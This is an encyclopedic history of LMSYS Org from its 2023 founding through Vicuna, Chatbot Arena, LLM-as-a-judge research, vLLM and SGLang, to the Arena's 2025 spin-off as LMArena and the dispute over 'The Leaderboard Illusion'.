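# LMSYS Org: its founding by students and faculty in 2023 and its history to 2026

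## How LMSYS began: the founders and Vicuna, to March 2023

LMSYS, short for Large Model Systems Organization, is an American research group that develops open software, models and tests for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Students and faculty at several universities started it in early 2023 as an informal collaboration centered at the University of California, Berkeley. Its first release was the chatbot Vicuna, on March 30. Within weeks it launched Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Chatbot Arena has since become a separate company. LMSYS has been a non-profit corporation since September 2024 and says its mission is to make large AI models "accessible to everyone". It now hosts SGLang, software for running such models.

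### A closed chatbot and an open base model

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, without publishing the model or the details of its training. Anyone could use it, but university researchers could not inspect, modify or reproduce it. At Stanford, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Alpaca* that academics had no easily accessible model that came close to OpenAI's.

In February 2023, Meta released LLaMA, a family of base models for researchers to build on, under a license that ruled out commercial use. A base model has been trained on a large amount of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), but not yet to hold a conversation. In *LLaMA* (2023), Meta's researchers reported that their version with 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3, which was more than ten times larger.

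LLaMA had strong scores but was not pleasant to talk to. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes an exchange in which a user asks for three examples of how the Federal Reserve's bond purchases affect daily life. LLaMA-13B produced a list that repeated the same few words about increasing the money supply. Vicuna-13B is LLaMA-13B after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, in this case examples of good conversation. It produced short paragraphs on interest rates, inflation and employment.

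The Stanford group had shown on March 13 how little this could cost. They used 175 human-written pairs of instructions and answers to prompt an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, to generate 52,000 more in the same style, for less than $500. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on the result took three hours on eight GPUs, the processors that most language models run on, and cost less than $100. The five student authors then compared answers from their model, Alpaca, with answers from text-davinci-003, without knowing which model had written which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89, though Taori and colleagues conceded that the test was small. Alpaca had also been trained on single requests with short answers, so it had little training in conversations of several turns.

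### The Sky Computing Lab

The founders of LMSYS were mostly systems researchers, who specialize in making heavy computation run fast and cheaply on many machines. Several worked in Berkeley's Sky Computing Lab under two professors, Ion Stoica and Joseph Gonzalez. The lab was new in 2022 and originally aimed to free companies from dependence on any one cloud provider. Its industry sponsors included Nexla, a data company that joined as a founding member that December.

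Its predecessor at Berkeley, RISELab, had a record of turning research code into companies. Both professors had been among RISELab's directors and had founded companies. BigDATAwire (2017) noted that Apple had bought Gonzalez's machine learning firm, Turi, in 2016. According to his biography on Sched, a conference program site, Stoica co-founded Conviva in 2006, Databricks in 2013 and Anyscale in 2019.

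Most of the Vicuna team had already written papers together. *Alpa* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2022) presented a program that decides how to spread the training of a very large model over many GPUs. Engineers can divide a single operation, such as a matrix multiplication, among several GPUs, which must then exchange a great deal of data. Or they can give successive stages of the model to different groups of GPUs, which reduces the traffic but leaves some GPUs idle. Until then, specialists had mostly worked out by hand how to combine the two methods. Alpa searches for a good combination automatically, and on one type of model it ran 9.7 times as fast as a hand-tuned competing system on four machines. Seven of the paper's twelve authors also worked on Vicuna: Lianmin Zheng, Zhuohan Li, Hao Zhang, Yonghao Zhuang, Eric Xing, Gonzalez and Stoica.

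Ying Sheng, a doctoral student at Stanford, joined the group through a different project. In March 2023, *FlexGen* (Sheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) showed how to run a model with 175 billion parameters on one GPU with 16 gigabytes of memory, even though the model's weights alone fill 325 gigabytes. FlexGen keeps most of the model in ordinary memory or on disk and loads it piece by piece, handling many requests together so that each slow transfer serves all of them. It generated about one token per second across all requests, which is far too slow for chat but usable for overnight jobs. Li, Gonzalez and Stoica were co-authors of this paper too.

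Wei-Lin Chiang, a Berkeley doctoral student, had been working on SkyPilot, a tool for running jobs across clouds. ChatGPT prompted him to turn to building an open model, according to Balkansky and Reeder's *Building the Future*. "It started out as just a fun project," Chiang told them. Balkansky and Reeder are partners at Sequoia Capital, which later gave Chiang a fellowship, so theirs is a friendly account.

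### How the team made Vicuna

The team trained Vicuna on data from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their conversations with ChatGPT. According to LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), they gathered about 70,000 conversations through the site's public interface, converted the web pages back to formatted plain text, removed inappropriate or low-quality samples and split long conversations into segments short enough for the model to process. Vicuna therefore learned to imitate ChatGPT's side of real conversations, which OpenAI's users had already created at no cost to the team.

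LMSYS described its dataset of 70,000 conversations as 40 times larger than Alpaca's, which had 52,000 examples. It had only a third more entries, and length accounts for the rest of the difference. Zheng and colleagues later measured Alpaca's average answer at 65 tokens. In an enlarged ShareGPT collection of 125,000 conversations, the average answer was 373 tokens and the average conversation had almost three turns.

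The team started from the Alpaca training code and changed how it computed the loss, a measure of how wrong a model's predictions of each next token are. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce this loss. The shared conversations contained both users' messages and the chatbot's replies, but the Vicuna team computed the loss only on the replies. The model used the users' messages as context but wasn't trained to produce them.

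They also raised the context length, the longest stretch of text the model handles at once, from 512 tokens to 2,048. Memory was the obstacle, because a model like LLaMA compares the tokens in a text with one another, and four times the length means about sixteen times as many comparisons. To save memory, the team used two existing techniques. Gradient checkpointing discards intermediate results and recalculates them when needed, and FlashAttention works through the comparisons in blocks without storing the full table of results.

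Training took one day on eight Nvidia A100 data-center GPUs. To save money, the team used spot instances, which are idle machines that cloud companies rent out at a discount but can take back at any moment. SkyPilot restarted the work after each interruption and moved it to another zone where machines were available. The team reported that this cut the cost of training the 13-billion-parameter model from around $1,000 to $300, and a 7-billion-parameter version from $500 to about $140.

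The $300 figure became famous, but it covers only the last step, fine-tuning, which took eight GPUs a day, or about 190 GPU-hours. LMSYS put the training of the underlying model, LLaMA-13B, at 135,000 GPU-hours, about 700 times as much, and Meta had paid for that. MBZUAI's *Collaboration releases Vicuna* (2023), a press release from one of the universities involved, compared the $300 with more than $4 million for ChatGPT, although the first figure covers only fine-tuning and the second covers making the whole model. The Decoder's *Vicuna* made a fairer comparison, with Alpaca, and reported that Vicuna cost half as much because its data were free. For the 7-billion-parameter versions, however, training alone cost $140 for Vicuna and less than $100 for Alpaca.

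### GPT-4 as examiner

The team used GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, to write test questions for the chatbot and grade its answers. They chose eight categories of question, including role-play, coding and mathematics, and Fermi problems, which ask for a rough estimate of an unknown quantity. GPT-4 generated the questions, and the team selected ten in each category. For each question, they showed GPT-4 one answer from Vicuna and one from a rival, and asked it to score each out of 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. The highest possible total over the 80 questions was 800.

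| Rival | Rival's total | Vicuna's total | Vicuna's total as a share of the rival's |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 513 | 694 | 135% |
| Alpaca-13B | 583 | 704 | 121% |
| Google Bard | 664 | 655.5 | 99% |
| ChatGPT | 693 | 638 | 92% |

The claim in the announcement's title that Vicuna had 90% of ChatGPT's quality comes from the last row, where Vicuna's 638 is 92% of ChatGPT's 693. But GPT-4 preferred ChatGPT's answer on 55% of the questions, and rated Vicuna's equal or better on the other 45%.

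A ratio of total scores makes models look closer than they are, because even a poor answer usually earns several points. GPT-4 preferred Vicuna to Alpaca on more than 90% of the questions, yet Alpaca's total was still 83% of Vicuna's. Vicuna's 92% of ChatGPT's total therefore put it clearly behind ChatGPT. Vicuna's total also depended on which model it was compared with. It scored 704 against Alpaca and 638 against ChatGPT, and that 66-point difference is larger than the 55-point gap between Vicuna and ChatGPT.

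In a note to the title, the team called the test "a fun and non-scientific evaluation with GPT-4", and they warned that GPT-4 was a weak judge of code and mathematics. It also missed an error in economics. In the Federal Reserve example, Vicuna wrote that bond purchases may push interest rates up, when they normally push them down, and GPT-4 praised the answer as accurate. "People questioned the idea that our model was actually better," Chiang told Balkansky and Reeder. Those doubts led the group to create Chatbot Arena and to formally study LLM-as-a-judge, the use of one language model to grade others.

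### Release and restrictions

The group bought the domain lmsys.org to publish its announcement and host a demo, which drew millions of visitors within two weeks, according to Balkansky and Reeder. MBZUAI reported that the project received more than 12,000 stars, or user bookmarks, on the code-sharing site GitHub over a similar period. It also explained that Vicuna was named after the vicuña, a relative of the llama.

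LMSYS called Vicuna open-source, which was accurate for the code. It released FastChat, the code for training, serving and evaluating the chatbot, under the permissive Apache 2.0 license. The model was more restricted because LLaMA's license barred commercial use and OpenAI's terms barred using ChatGPT's answers, which were part of Vicuna's training data, to develop competing models. The team therefore offered the demonstration as a research preview for non-commercial use only. It released the 13-billion-parameter weights in a form that, as The Decoder reported, required users to already have a copy of LLaMA-13B.

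The team kept the conversations private, saying in its announcement that it had no plan to release them. It gave no reason there, though it listed ShareGPT's privacy practices among the rules that bound the project. Other researchers could run the same code on their own data, but they could not reproduce Vicuna exactly or inspect its training data.

### Who founded the group

LMSYS was not a legal entity in 2023, so there are no incorporation papers from that year naming its founders. The closest thing to a list of founders is the team list at the end of the Vicuna announcement, which names nine people as students and three as advisors. All twelve also co-wrote the June 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues, which gives a university for each.

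| Name | Role in the announcement | Position in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Wei-Lin Chiang | Student | PhD student, UC Berkeley |
| Zhuohan Li | Student | PhD student, UC Berkeley |
| Zi Lin | Student | Student, UC San Diego |
| Ying Sheng | Student | PhD student, Stanford |
| Zhanghao Wu | Student | Student, UC Berkeley |
| Hao Zhang | Student | Postdoctoral researcher, UC Berkeley, then assistant professor, UC San Diego |
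| Lianmin Zheng | Student | PhD student, UC Berkeley |
| Siyuan Zhuang | Student | Student, UC Berkeley |
| Yonghao Zhuang | Student | PhD student, Carnegie Mellon |
| Joseph Gonzalez | Adviser | Professor, UC Berkeley |
| Ion Stoica | Adviser | Professor, UC Berkeley, and director of the Sky Computing Lab |
| Eric Xing | Adviser | Professor, Carnegie Mellon, and president of MBZUAI |

Hao Zhang was no longer a student. According to *Hao Zhang*, a biography published by Snowflake, where he later worked, he finished his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon under Xing in 2020 and went to Berkeley in 2021 as a postdoctoral researcher with Stoica. His page at UC San Diego dates his assistant professorship there from 2023, and the June paper lists both affiliations. He and Zheng were the two contacts for the Vicuna work.

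Zhang also connects several of the universities. He had studied under Xing and worked from 2016 to 2021 at Petuum, the company Xing founded. Yonghao Zhuang had been Zhang's undergraduate intern before starting a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon. In November 2020, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi announced Xing's appointment as president (MBZUAI, 2020). He remained a professor at Carnegie Mellon, and Milken Institute's *Eric Xing* lists both posts.

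Later accounts name different people from the twelve. Snowflake and UC San Diego present Zhang as a co-founder. Ant Open Source's *The Community Stories of vLLM and SGLang* (2025) credits Zheng, "Stanford's Ying Sheng, and several scholars". Balkansky and Reeder name Zheng, Sheng, Zhang and Chiang from the group behind Vicuna. Zheng appears in every account that names more than one person, and the other names seem to depend on whom the writer is writing about.

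The list of founding universities has changed as well. In its early description of itself, LMSYS named Berkeley, UC San Diego and Carnegie Mellon. KDnuggets' *Chatbot Arena* (2023), written that May, mentioned students and faculty from Berkeley alone. Today LMSYS describes its origin as a collaboration of five universities, adding Stanford and MBZUAI. The Vicuna announcement had already credited all five, but Stanford and MBZUAI contributed few people. Sheng was the only team member from Stanford, and she became a visiting researcher at the Sky Computing Lab that same year. MBZUAI was represented by Xing, its president, and the team thanked his colleague Qirong Ho for support with the computers that ran the demonstration. Eight of the twelve team members, counting Zhang, were at Berkeley.

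## From one chatbot to a research group, April 2023 to mid-2024

### The launch of Chatbot Arena

Besides the doubts about GPT-4's verdict on Vicuna, the Vicuna test offered no good way to rank together all the new open chatbots that developers were releasing every week. In its announcement of Chatbot Arena on May 3, LMSYS wrote that a good system should rank many models without testing every pair, and should place a new model after relatively few trials. Standard academic benchmarks did not help much, because they use programs to score answers and people mostly ask chatbots open-ended questions.

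LMSYS let visitors to a website ask the questions and judge the answers. After accepting the terms of use, a visitor could type any prompt without registering. The site sent it to two anonymous models and showed their answers side by side. The visitor could vote for one answer, choose "tie" or "both are bad", or continue the conversation with both models until one seemed better. The site revealed the models' names only after the vote. LMSYS ignored votes from people who already knew the names, and it filtered out conversations in which a word such as "GPT" or "Anthropic" revealed a model's identity.

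Sources date the launch of Chatbot Arena to either April or May 2023. The first votes date from April 24, and *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) states that the site had been running since April. LMSYS gave the date as May, the month of the announcement, in its December 2023 update and its later policy page.

### From votes to ratings

LMSYS first ranked the models by Elo rating, a system best known from chess. The difference between two players' ratings predicts the result of a match. If models A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the probability that A wins is:

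$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

At ratings of 1,200 and 1,000, the exponent is −0.5 and the power of ten is about 0.32. The stronger model should therefore win 1/1.32, or 76%, of the time. After each vote, the winner takes points from the loser, and an upset moves more points than an expected result. If a vote can move at most 10 points, the stronger model here gains 2.4 points by winning and loses 7.6 by losing.

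The first leaderboard ranked nine open models using 4,700 votes. Vicuna-13B came first with 1,169 points, ahead of Koala, another Berkeley chatbot, with 1,082. LMSYS added GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude the following week. By June 19, according to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8*, GPT-4 led with 1,227 points, while GPT-3.5 had 1,130 and Vicuna-13B had 1,061. The rating formula implies that GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, would beat Vicuna about 60% of the time. In March, GPT-4 had similarly preferred ChatGPT to Vicuna 55% of the time.

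Elo ratings give recent games more weight than old ones, which suits chess players because they improve and decline. Most chatbots stay the same after release, but their Arena ratings varied considerably depending on the order in which votes arrived. LMSYS at first shuffled the votes into 1,000 orders and recalculated the ratings for each. This produced stable scores, but the margins of error were too wide.

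In December 2023 the group announced its move to the Bradley-Terry model, which uses the same kind of curve to turn a difference in ratings into a chance of winning. It assumes that each model's strength is fixed and finds the ratings that make all the recorded votes most likely, so the order of the votes no longer matters. The ranking hardly changed, but the margins of error became more accurate and were wider for new models with few votes.

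A company can change a commercial model without notice, which breaks the assumption that a model's strength stays fixed. LMSYS therefore began to rate dated versions separately, and found the March 2023 version of GPT-4 about 50 points ahead of the June version. It could not tell whether voters really preferred the March version, because the mix of visitors might have changed and that version had never faced the models added after its retirement from the site. LMSYS brought the March version back to collect new votes.

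To check the voters' judgments, Chiang and colleagues also asked Berkeley graduate students to judge a sample of the same battles, without seeing the models' names, and to look up the facts. The students agreed with the original voters 73% to 83% of the time and with each other 79% to 90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the gap to voters who made mistakes or missed factual errors. They also acknowledged that the site probably attracted mainly hobbyists and researchers, whose questions may differ from those of the general public.

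Detecting bad votes was harder. The team built a statistical test to flag visitors whose votes departed from the usual pattern, and tried it on 25 normal users and 25 whose prompts were repetitive or meaningless. A strict setting caught 13 of the 25 abnormal users and wrongly flagged one normal user. A looser setting caught 21 but wrongly flagged eight.

### Testing the AI judge

Votes take time to collect, so the group still wanted an automatic test for new models. In June 2023, Zheng and colleagues studied how well GPT-4 could stand in for human voters. For this they wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions in eight categories, with a follow-up to each question. In one example, the model has to write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it with every sentence starting with the letter A.

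Six models answered the questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes comparing the answers in pairs. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human judges 85% of the time and the humans agreed with each other 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With ties included, the figures for the first question in each conversation were 66% and 63%, compared with 33% for guessing. On a sample of 3,000 Arena votes, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the voters 87% of the time.

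Agreement varied widely around these averages. GPT-4 and the humans agreed almost always when one model was much better than the other, but only about 70% of the time when the two were close. GPT-4 was therefore least reliable when ranking models close together on a leaderboard, which is when people most need a judge.

The study also measured several biases:

- **Position.** The researchers showed each judge two similar answers and then swapped their order. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude in 24%. The remedy was to ask twice and count a win only if the same answer won in both orders.
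- **Length.** They padded 23 answers by repeating a list in different words. GPT-3.5 and Claude each preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time.
- **Own answers.** GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than humans did, and Claude gave its own 25% more. GPT-3.5 did not favor itself. The researchers had too little data to conclude that judges prefer their own work.
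- **Mathematics.** GPT-4 accepted wrong answers in 14 of 20 trials, including one to an elementary problem that it could solve when asked separately. When it first solved each problem on its own and then used that solution as a reference, the failures fell to three.

LMSYS added MT-Bench scores to its leaderboard in June. GPT-4 graded each answer out of 10, giving Vicuna-13B an average of 6.39 and GPT-3.5 (ChatGPT) an average of 7.94. Vicuna's score was 80% of ChatGPT's, compared with 92% in March, when the questions and grading method were different.

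LLM-as-a-judge has since become routine, though its reliability is still in doubt. On *JudgeBench* (2024), which tests judges on pairs of correct and incorrect answers, a judge built on GPT-4o scored 57%, little better than guessing. Researchers have continued to train specialized judges, including a multilingual series in 2025. *FairJudge* (2026) calls LLM-as-a-judge a practical way to evaluate models, with robustness and generalization still among the open problems.

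### Serving millions of users

LMSYS offered the Vicuna demo and the Arena for free, and by September 2023 it was running 25 models on dozens of A100 GPUs. The website ran on FastChat, which had begun as the code for Vicuna and now handled chats with many models at once. FastChat first ran the models with a standard library from the company Hugging Face, which became a bottleneck as traffic grew.

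The replacement was vLLM, a Sky Computing Lab project led by Woosuk Kwon and Zhuohan Li. vLLM is a serving engine, software that runs a trained model and answers many users' requests at once. It was not an LMSYS project, but seven of the nine people who wrote its paper had been on the Vicuna team.

vLLM saves memory. To produce each new token, a language model refers back to numbers it has already computed for every earlier token, and the serving engine keeps these in GPU memory. For one model with 13 billion parameters, they take 800 kilobytes per token, or about 1.6 gigabytes for a text of 2,048 tokens. Earlier engines could not know how long an answer would be, so they reserved one unbroken stretch of memory for the longest possible text. Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, found that only 20% to 38% of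 this memory held useful data. Their engine divides the memory into small blocks and assigns them as the text grows, much as an operating system manages a computer's memory. More conversations then fit on each GPU. vLLM handled two to four times as many requests as leading engines, with the same delay for users.

LMSYS began using vLLM in mid-April 2023, two months before its public release. Kwon, Li and colleagues reported in *vLLM* that the software soon handled more than half of the Arena's requests and halved the number of GPUs LMSYS needed for that traffic. vLLM processed an average of 30,000 requests a day. According to its project page, it has since become a community project with contributors from universities and companies.

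### Other models and systems

LMSYS continued to train chatbots for a while. It released FastChat-T5, a small model built on Google's FLAN-T5, under the Apache 2.0 license, which allows commercial use. In June 2023 it added a 33-billion-parameter Vicuna and, as with the earlier versions, allowed only non-commercial use.

That month it also released LongChat, which could handle 16,384 tokens at once, eight times as many as the LLaMA models it was built on. LLaMA had been trained only on position numbers up to 2,048. The team divided every position number by eight, so that token 10,000 was given position 1,250, and then fine-tuned the model on long conversations from Vicuna's training data. They estimated that fine-tuning cost about $300 for the 7-billion-parameter version and $700 for the 13-billion one.

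The team also tested whether long-context models could handle their advertised context lengths. In *How Long Can Open-Source LLMs Truly Promise on Context Length?* (2023), LMSYS asked models to recall the first topic of a long conversation. MPT-7B-StoryWriter, an open model advertised for 84,000 tokens, had barely 50% accuracy at 16,000. LongChat did well on this task, but on a harder test, finding one number in a long document, its accuracy dropped as the text neared the model's context limit.

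*S-LoRA* (November 2023) presented a system for reducing the cost of offering many customized models. A LoRA adapter is a small set of extra parameters that adapts a base model to a particular task or customer. A company with 1,000 adapters can run them all on one shared copy of the base model. The system could serve thousands of adapters from a single machine by managing their memory together and processing requests for different adapters in the same batch. In January 2024 the group released SGLang, the serving engine that later became its main project.

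RouteLLM, from mid-2024, put the Arena's votes to a new use: training a router. A router is a program that decides whether to send a question to an expensive model or a cheaper one. According to *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025), the training data consisted of 80,000 Arena battles and 120,000 synthetic examples. The router estimates from the question alone how likely the stronger model is to give the better answer, so an operator can reserve that model for questions where the probability is high. Ong and colleagues (2025) reported in *RouteLLM* that this cut costs by more than half on public benchmarks without lowering quality.

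### Releasing the conversations

When the Arena opened, LMSYS published the votes but withheld the conversations because of concerns about privacy and offensive content. In July 2023 it released 33,000 conversations with their votes, after trying to remove personal information. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023) cited an estimate that Meta had spent about $8 million on similar but unreleased data for Llama 2.

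In September, *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) described a much larger collection of one million conversations with 25 models, from about 210,000 internet addresses and in more than 150 languages. Unlike Vicuna's training data, these conversations came from LMSYS's own site, where users had agreed to their release by accepting the terms of use. The collection includes no votes, and almost half of the conversations are with Vicuna-13B, the site's default model.

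LMSYS left unsafe conversations in the dataset so that researchers could study them. OpenAI's automatic filter flagged about 5% of all the conversations, and the team found that it missed many more unsafe ones. The team also took 50 conversations in which users had tried to get around a model's safeguards and tested them on other models. The filter flagged content from Vicuna-13B, which had no safety training, in 66% of cases, compared with 34% for GPT-4 and 16% for Meta's Llama-2-13B-chat.

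Researchers were still using the collection in 2026, when *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* analyzed its 777,453 English conversations. The paper cautioned that people who come to test models write more hostile and explicit prompts at the start.

### People, money and rules

LMSYS remained an informal group throughout this period, and different people led different projects. Zheng, Chiang and Sheng shared first authorship of the paper on AI judges, and Zheng and Chiang shared it for the million-conversation dataset. Dacheng Li and Rulin Shao, who had not been on the Vicuna team, led LongChat. Gonzalez and Stoica appear near the end of the author lists for all these projects, the usual place for supervisors. Hao Zhang, by then a professor, also did some of the engineering, including connecting vLLM to FastChat.

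Universities and companies paid for the work. MBZUAI donated computing power for the Arena's launch. The papers on AI judges, LMSYS-Chat-1M and S-LoRA acknowledge the same 11 donors, including Google, Microsoft, IBM, Intel and Anyscale, which suggests that the donors were supporting the researchers' lab in general more than particular projects. The Arena's own sponsors were Kaggle, MBZUAI, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Together AI, Anyscale and Hugging Face. Anyscale, one of Stoica's companies, also helped develop the RouteLLM router (Almahairi, 2024, *Now Available*).

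LMSYS said in its Arena policy that it accepted only gifts of money, cloud credits or model access, with "no strings attached", but one donor, Google, also had models on the leaderboard. As its main safeguard, the group published the code for the site and the rankings and promised to release 20% of the votes periodically. It would keep the rest private so that developers could not tune their models to them. The policy also let companies test unreleased models under anonymous labels and receive the ratings privately.

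The Arena grew quickly. The early totals below come from LMSYS's *Week 2* and *Week 4* leaderboard updates, and the last figure comes from the team's slides for ICML, a machine learning conference.

| Date | Votes | Models |
|---|---|---|
| May 1, 2023 | 4,700 | 9 |
| May 8, 2023 | 13,000 | 13 |
| May 22, 2023 | 27,000 | Not given |
| July 20, 2023 | 53,000 | 22 |
| December 7, 2023 | 130,000 | More than 45 |
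| January 2024 | 240,000 | More than 50 |
| July 2024 | 1.5 million | More than 100 |

The policy page is dated March 1, 2024, but its count of more than 800,000 votes and 90 models almost certainly comes from a later revision. The site had 240,000 votes in January and was gaining one or two thousand a day, which would have brought it to little more than 300,000 by March 1. LMSYS last updated the policy itself on May 31.

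The Arena team's author list grew from six people in May 2023 to eleven in the 2024 ICML paper. The May 2023 announcement listed Zheng and Sheng as joint first authors, followed by Chiang, Zhang, Gonzalez and Stoica. All six were also listed on the ICML paper, but Chiang now shared first authorship with Zheng, and Sheng was third. The paper added five people from Berkeley: Anastasios Angelopoulos, Tianle Li, Dacheng Li, Banghua Zhu and Michael Jordan. Dacheng Li and Tianle Li had already worked on LMSYS papers in 2023. Angelopoulos, who later co-founded the Arena company with Chiang and Stoica, did not co-write the Arena announcement, the study of AI judges or the million-conversation dataset. He joined the Arena after others had built it, and the paper he co-wrote made its rankings more statistically rigorous.

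## Chatbot Arena leaves and becomes a company, September 2024 to 2026

### A separate site

On September 20, 2024, Chatbot Arena got its own website, lmarena.ai. LMSYS wrote in *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* that the project was mature enough to "graduate and stand on its own", and that a separate site would give it more independence and help it keep growing. LMSYS said it would remain a close partner and incubate new projects. It added that the Arena had always been one of several projects, including Vicuna, S-LoRA and SGLang. LMSYS became a non-profit corporation the same month.

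The Arena team did not start a company straight away. In early 2025 the team, which now called the platform LMArena, wrote that it still relied on contributors and advisers. They were looking for ways to expand and wanted to offer "sustainable services for everyone". They had begun to compare models on building websites as well as on conversation.

### Llama 4

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, and one of its models, Maverick, ranked above OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on the Arena. But the Arena was testing a version labeled "Experimental", which Meta had customized to appeal to human voters, rather than the one Meta had released to the public.

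The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted LMArena's reply on his blog on April 8. LMArena wrote that Meta should have made the customization clearer, and that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers". It also added the public version of Maverick to the site and promised to update its leaderboard policy. In June, LMArena said its rule was to rank only publicly released models "with longer-term support".

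### From student project to company

On April 17, 2025, the team announced that it was starting a company. SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation platform LMArena is becoming a real startup* (2025) gave the company's legal name as Arena Intelligence Inc. According to McKay's *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company*, the site had about a million monthly visitors by then.

LMArena gave practical reasons for the change. The site was slow and full of bugs, and a company could pay to rebuild it. Some of the team had recently graduated from Berkeley and wanted to keep working on the project. The team had not settled on a business model but knew that AI companies wanted "neutral and reliable evaluation services". It also promised that the leaderboard would "never be biased towards (or against) any provider".

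The company has three founders. *Arena*, a page by Lightspeed, an investor in the company, lists Anastasios Angelopoulos as chief executive, Wei-Lin Chiang as chief technology officer and Ion Stoica as chairman. Of the six people who announced Chatbot Arena in May 2023, only Chiang and Stoica became founders.

The Arena's researchers moved into company roles, McKay reported, and the company kept the Arena name. FastChat's Apache license allows commercial use, so the company could use the old code without asking permission, but it rebuilt the site. It relaunched the site in late May 2025 and kept the old version online while it added missing features.

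The company continued the existing vote count. In its first funding announcement, LMArena (2025) reported more than three million votes, nearly all of which visitors must have cast before the company existed. There appears to be no public record of who now owns the votes and conversations that LMSYS had not published, on what terms the company took over the name, or whether LMSYS or the university received anything in return.

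### "The Leaderboard Illusion"

Less than two weeks after the company's announcement, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that the Arena's practices favored a few large companies. Eight of the thirteen authors worked at Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and said they began investigating the Arena after one of Cohere's open models seemed to appear in too few comparisons. The machine learning conference NeurIPS later accepted the paper.

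The researchers studied 243 models from 42 developers and two million battles, the Arena's term for its anonymous comparisons. Most of the battles came from data the Arena had published, which left out unreleased models. To find those, the researchers collected about 5,800 battles from the live site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They acknowledged that this method could misidentify some models.

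**Private testing.** The researchers found 27 private models from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4 and 10 from Google, but none from academic laboratories. A company that tests many versions can release only the one with the highest score. Scores vary, partly by luck and partly because some versions are better, so the best of several will on average score higher than a single entry.

The size of the advantage depends on how much the scores vary. Singh and colleagues reported their simulations inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. If scores follow a bell curve, the first figure requires a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the researchers had chosen the variation arbitrarily.

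The researchers also tested the Arena itself by entering two identical copies of a small Cohere model without telling the Arena team that they were the same. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena replied that the identical copies' scores were within the margins of error, which was correct, since each had a margin of about 20 points. But a company that can choose the higher of two scores benefits from luck, at least until new votes correct the score. LMArena argued that this correction happens quickly. It calculated that testing 50 versions would add about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain would shrink to zero with more votes.

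An 11-point lead means winning about 52% of votes, compared with 64% for a 100-point lead. By LMArena's estimate, the problem is therefore much smaller, but four models fell within a 17-point gap in Cohere's test. Even a temporary 11 points could move a new model up a few places around its release, when its ranking gets the most attention.

LMArena also defended choosing the best version as a legitimate use of the site, arguing that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. That defense is reasonable when the chosen version really is better, but it doesn't help a developer with only one entry.

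**Access to data.** When a company runs its own model for the Arena, it receives every question that visitors put to that model. From the number of battles, Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data, Google 19.2%, and 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, a combined 29.7%. Developers whose models ran on someone else's servers could use the public data or request 20% of the data from their own models' battles.

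Companies also collect more data by entering private versions. Cohere's share of the questions rose from 5.9% to 19.4% when it entered three versions instead of one.

The Arena also showed some models far more often than others. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles, while the maximum for Reka, a smaller company, was 3.3%. The Arena team's 2024 paper had proposed choosing the pairs of models that would reduce uncertainty in the rankings fastest. LMArena replied that it showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. Doing so also gave the companies already at the top more data.

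To test whether the data helped, the researchers fine-tuned three copies of the same Cohere base model on different amounts of Arena data. They compared the resulting models with a Llama model on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users, using GPT-4o as the judge.

| Arena data in the training mix | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
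| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled but general knowledge did not improve, so a company could use the data to do better on Arena questions without making a better model overall. LMArena objected that the result did not show a similar gain on the Arena itself, because Arena-Hard uses an AI judge and a fixed set of questions. The objection is fair, but the Arena team had published Arena-Hard, and Arena-Hard results correlate closely with the Arena's rankings.

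LMArena also disputed a figure of 8.8% for open models' share of the Arena, saying the true share was 40.9%. The figures differed mostly because Singh and colleagues counted fully open-source models separately from open-weight ones. The current version of their paper puts the fully open-source share at 8.9%. Adding the open-weight models brings the total to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

### What the Arena changed

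Singh and colleagues called private testing an undisclosed policy. LMArena answered that its rules for unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had capacity for. The policy had described private testing, but LMArena promised to state explicitly that companies could test several versions, which suggests that the policy had not made this clear.

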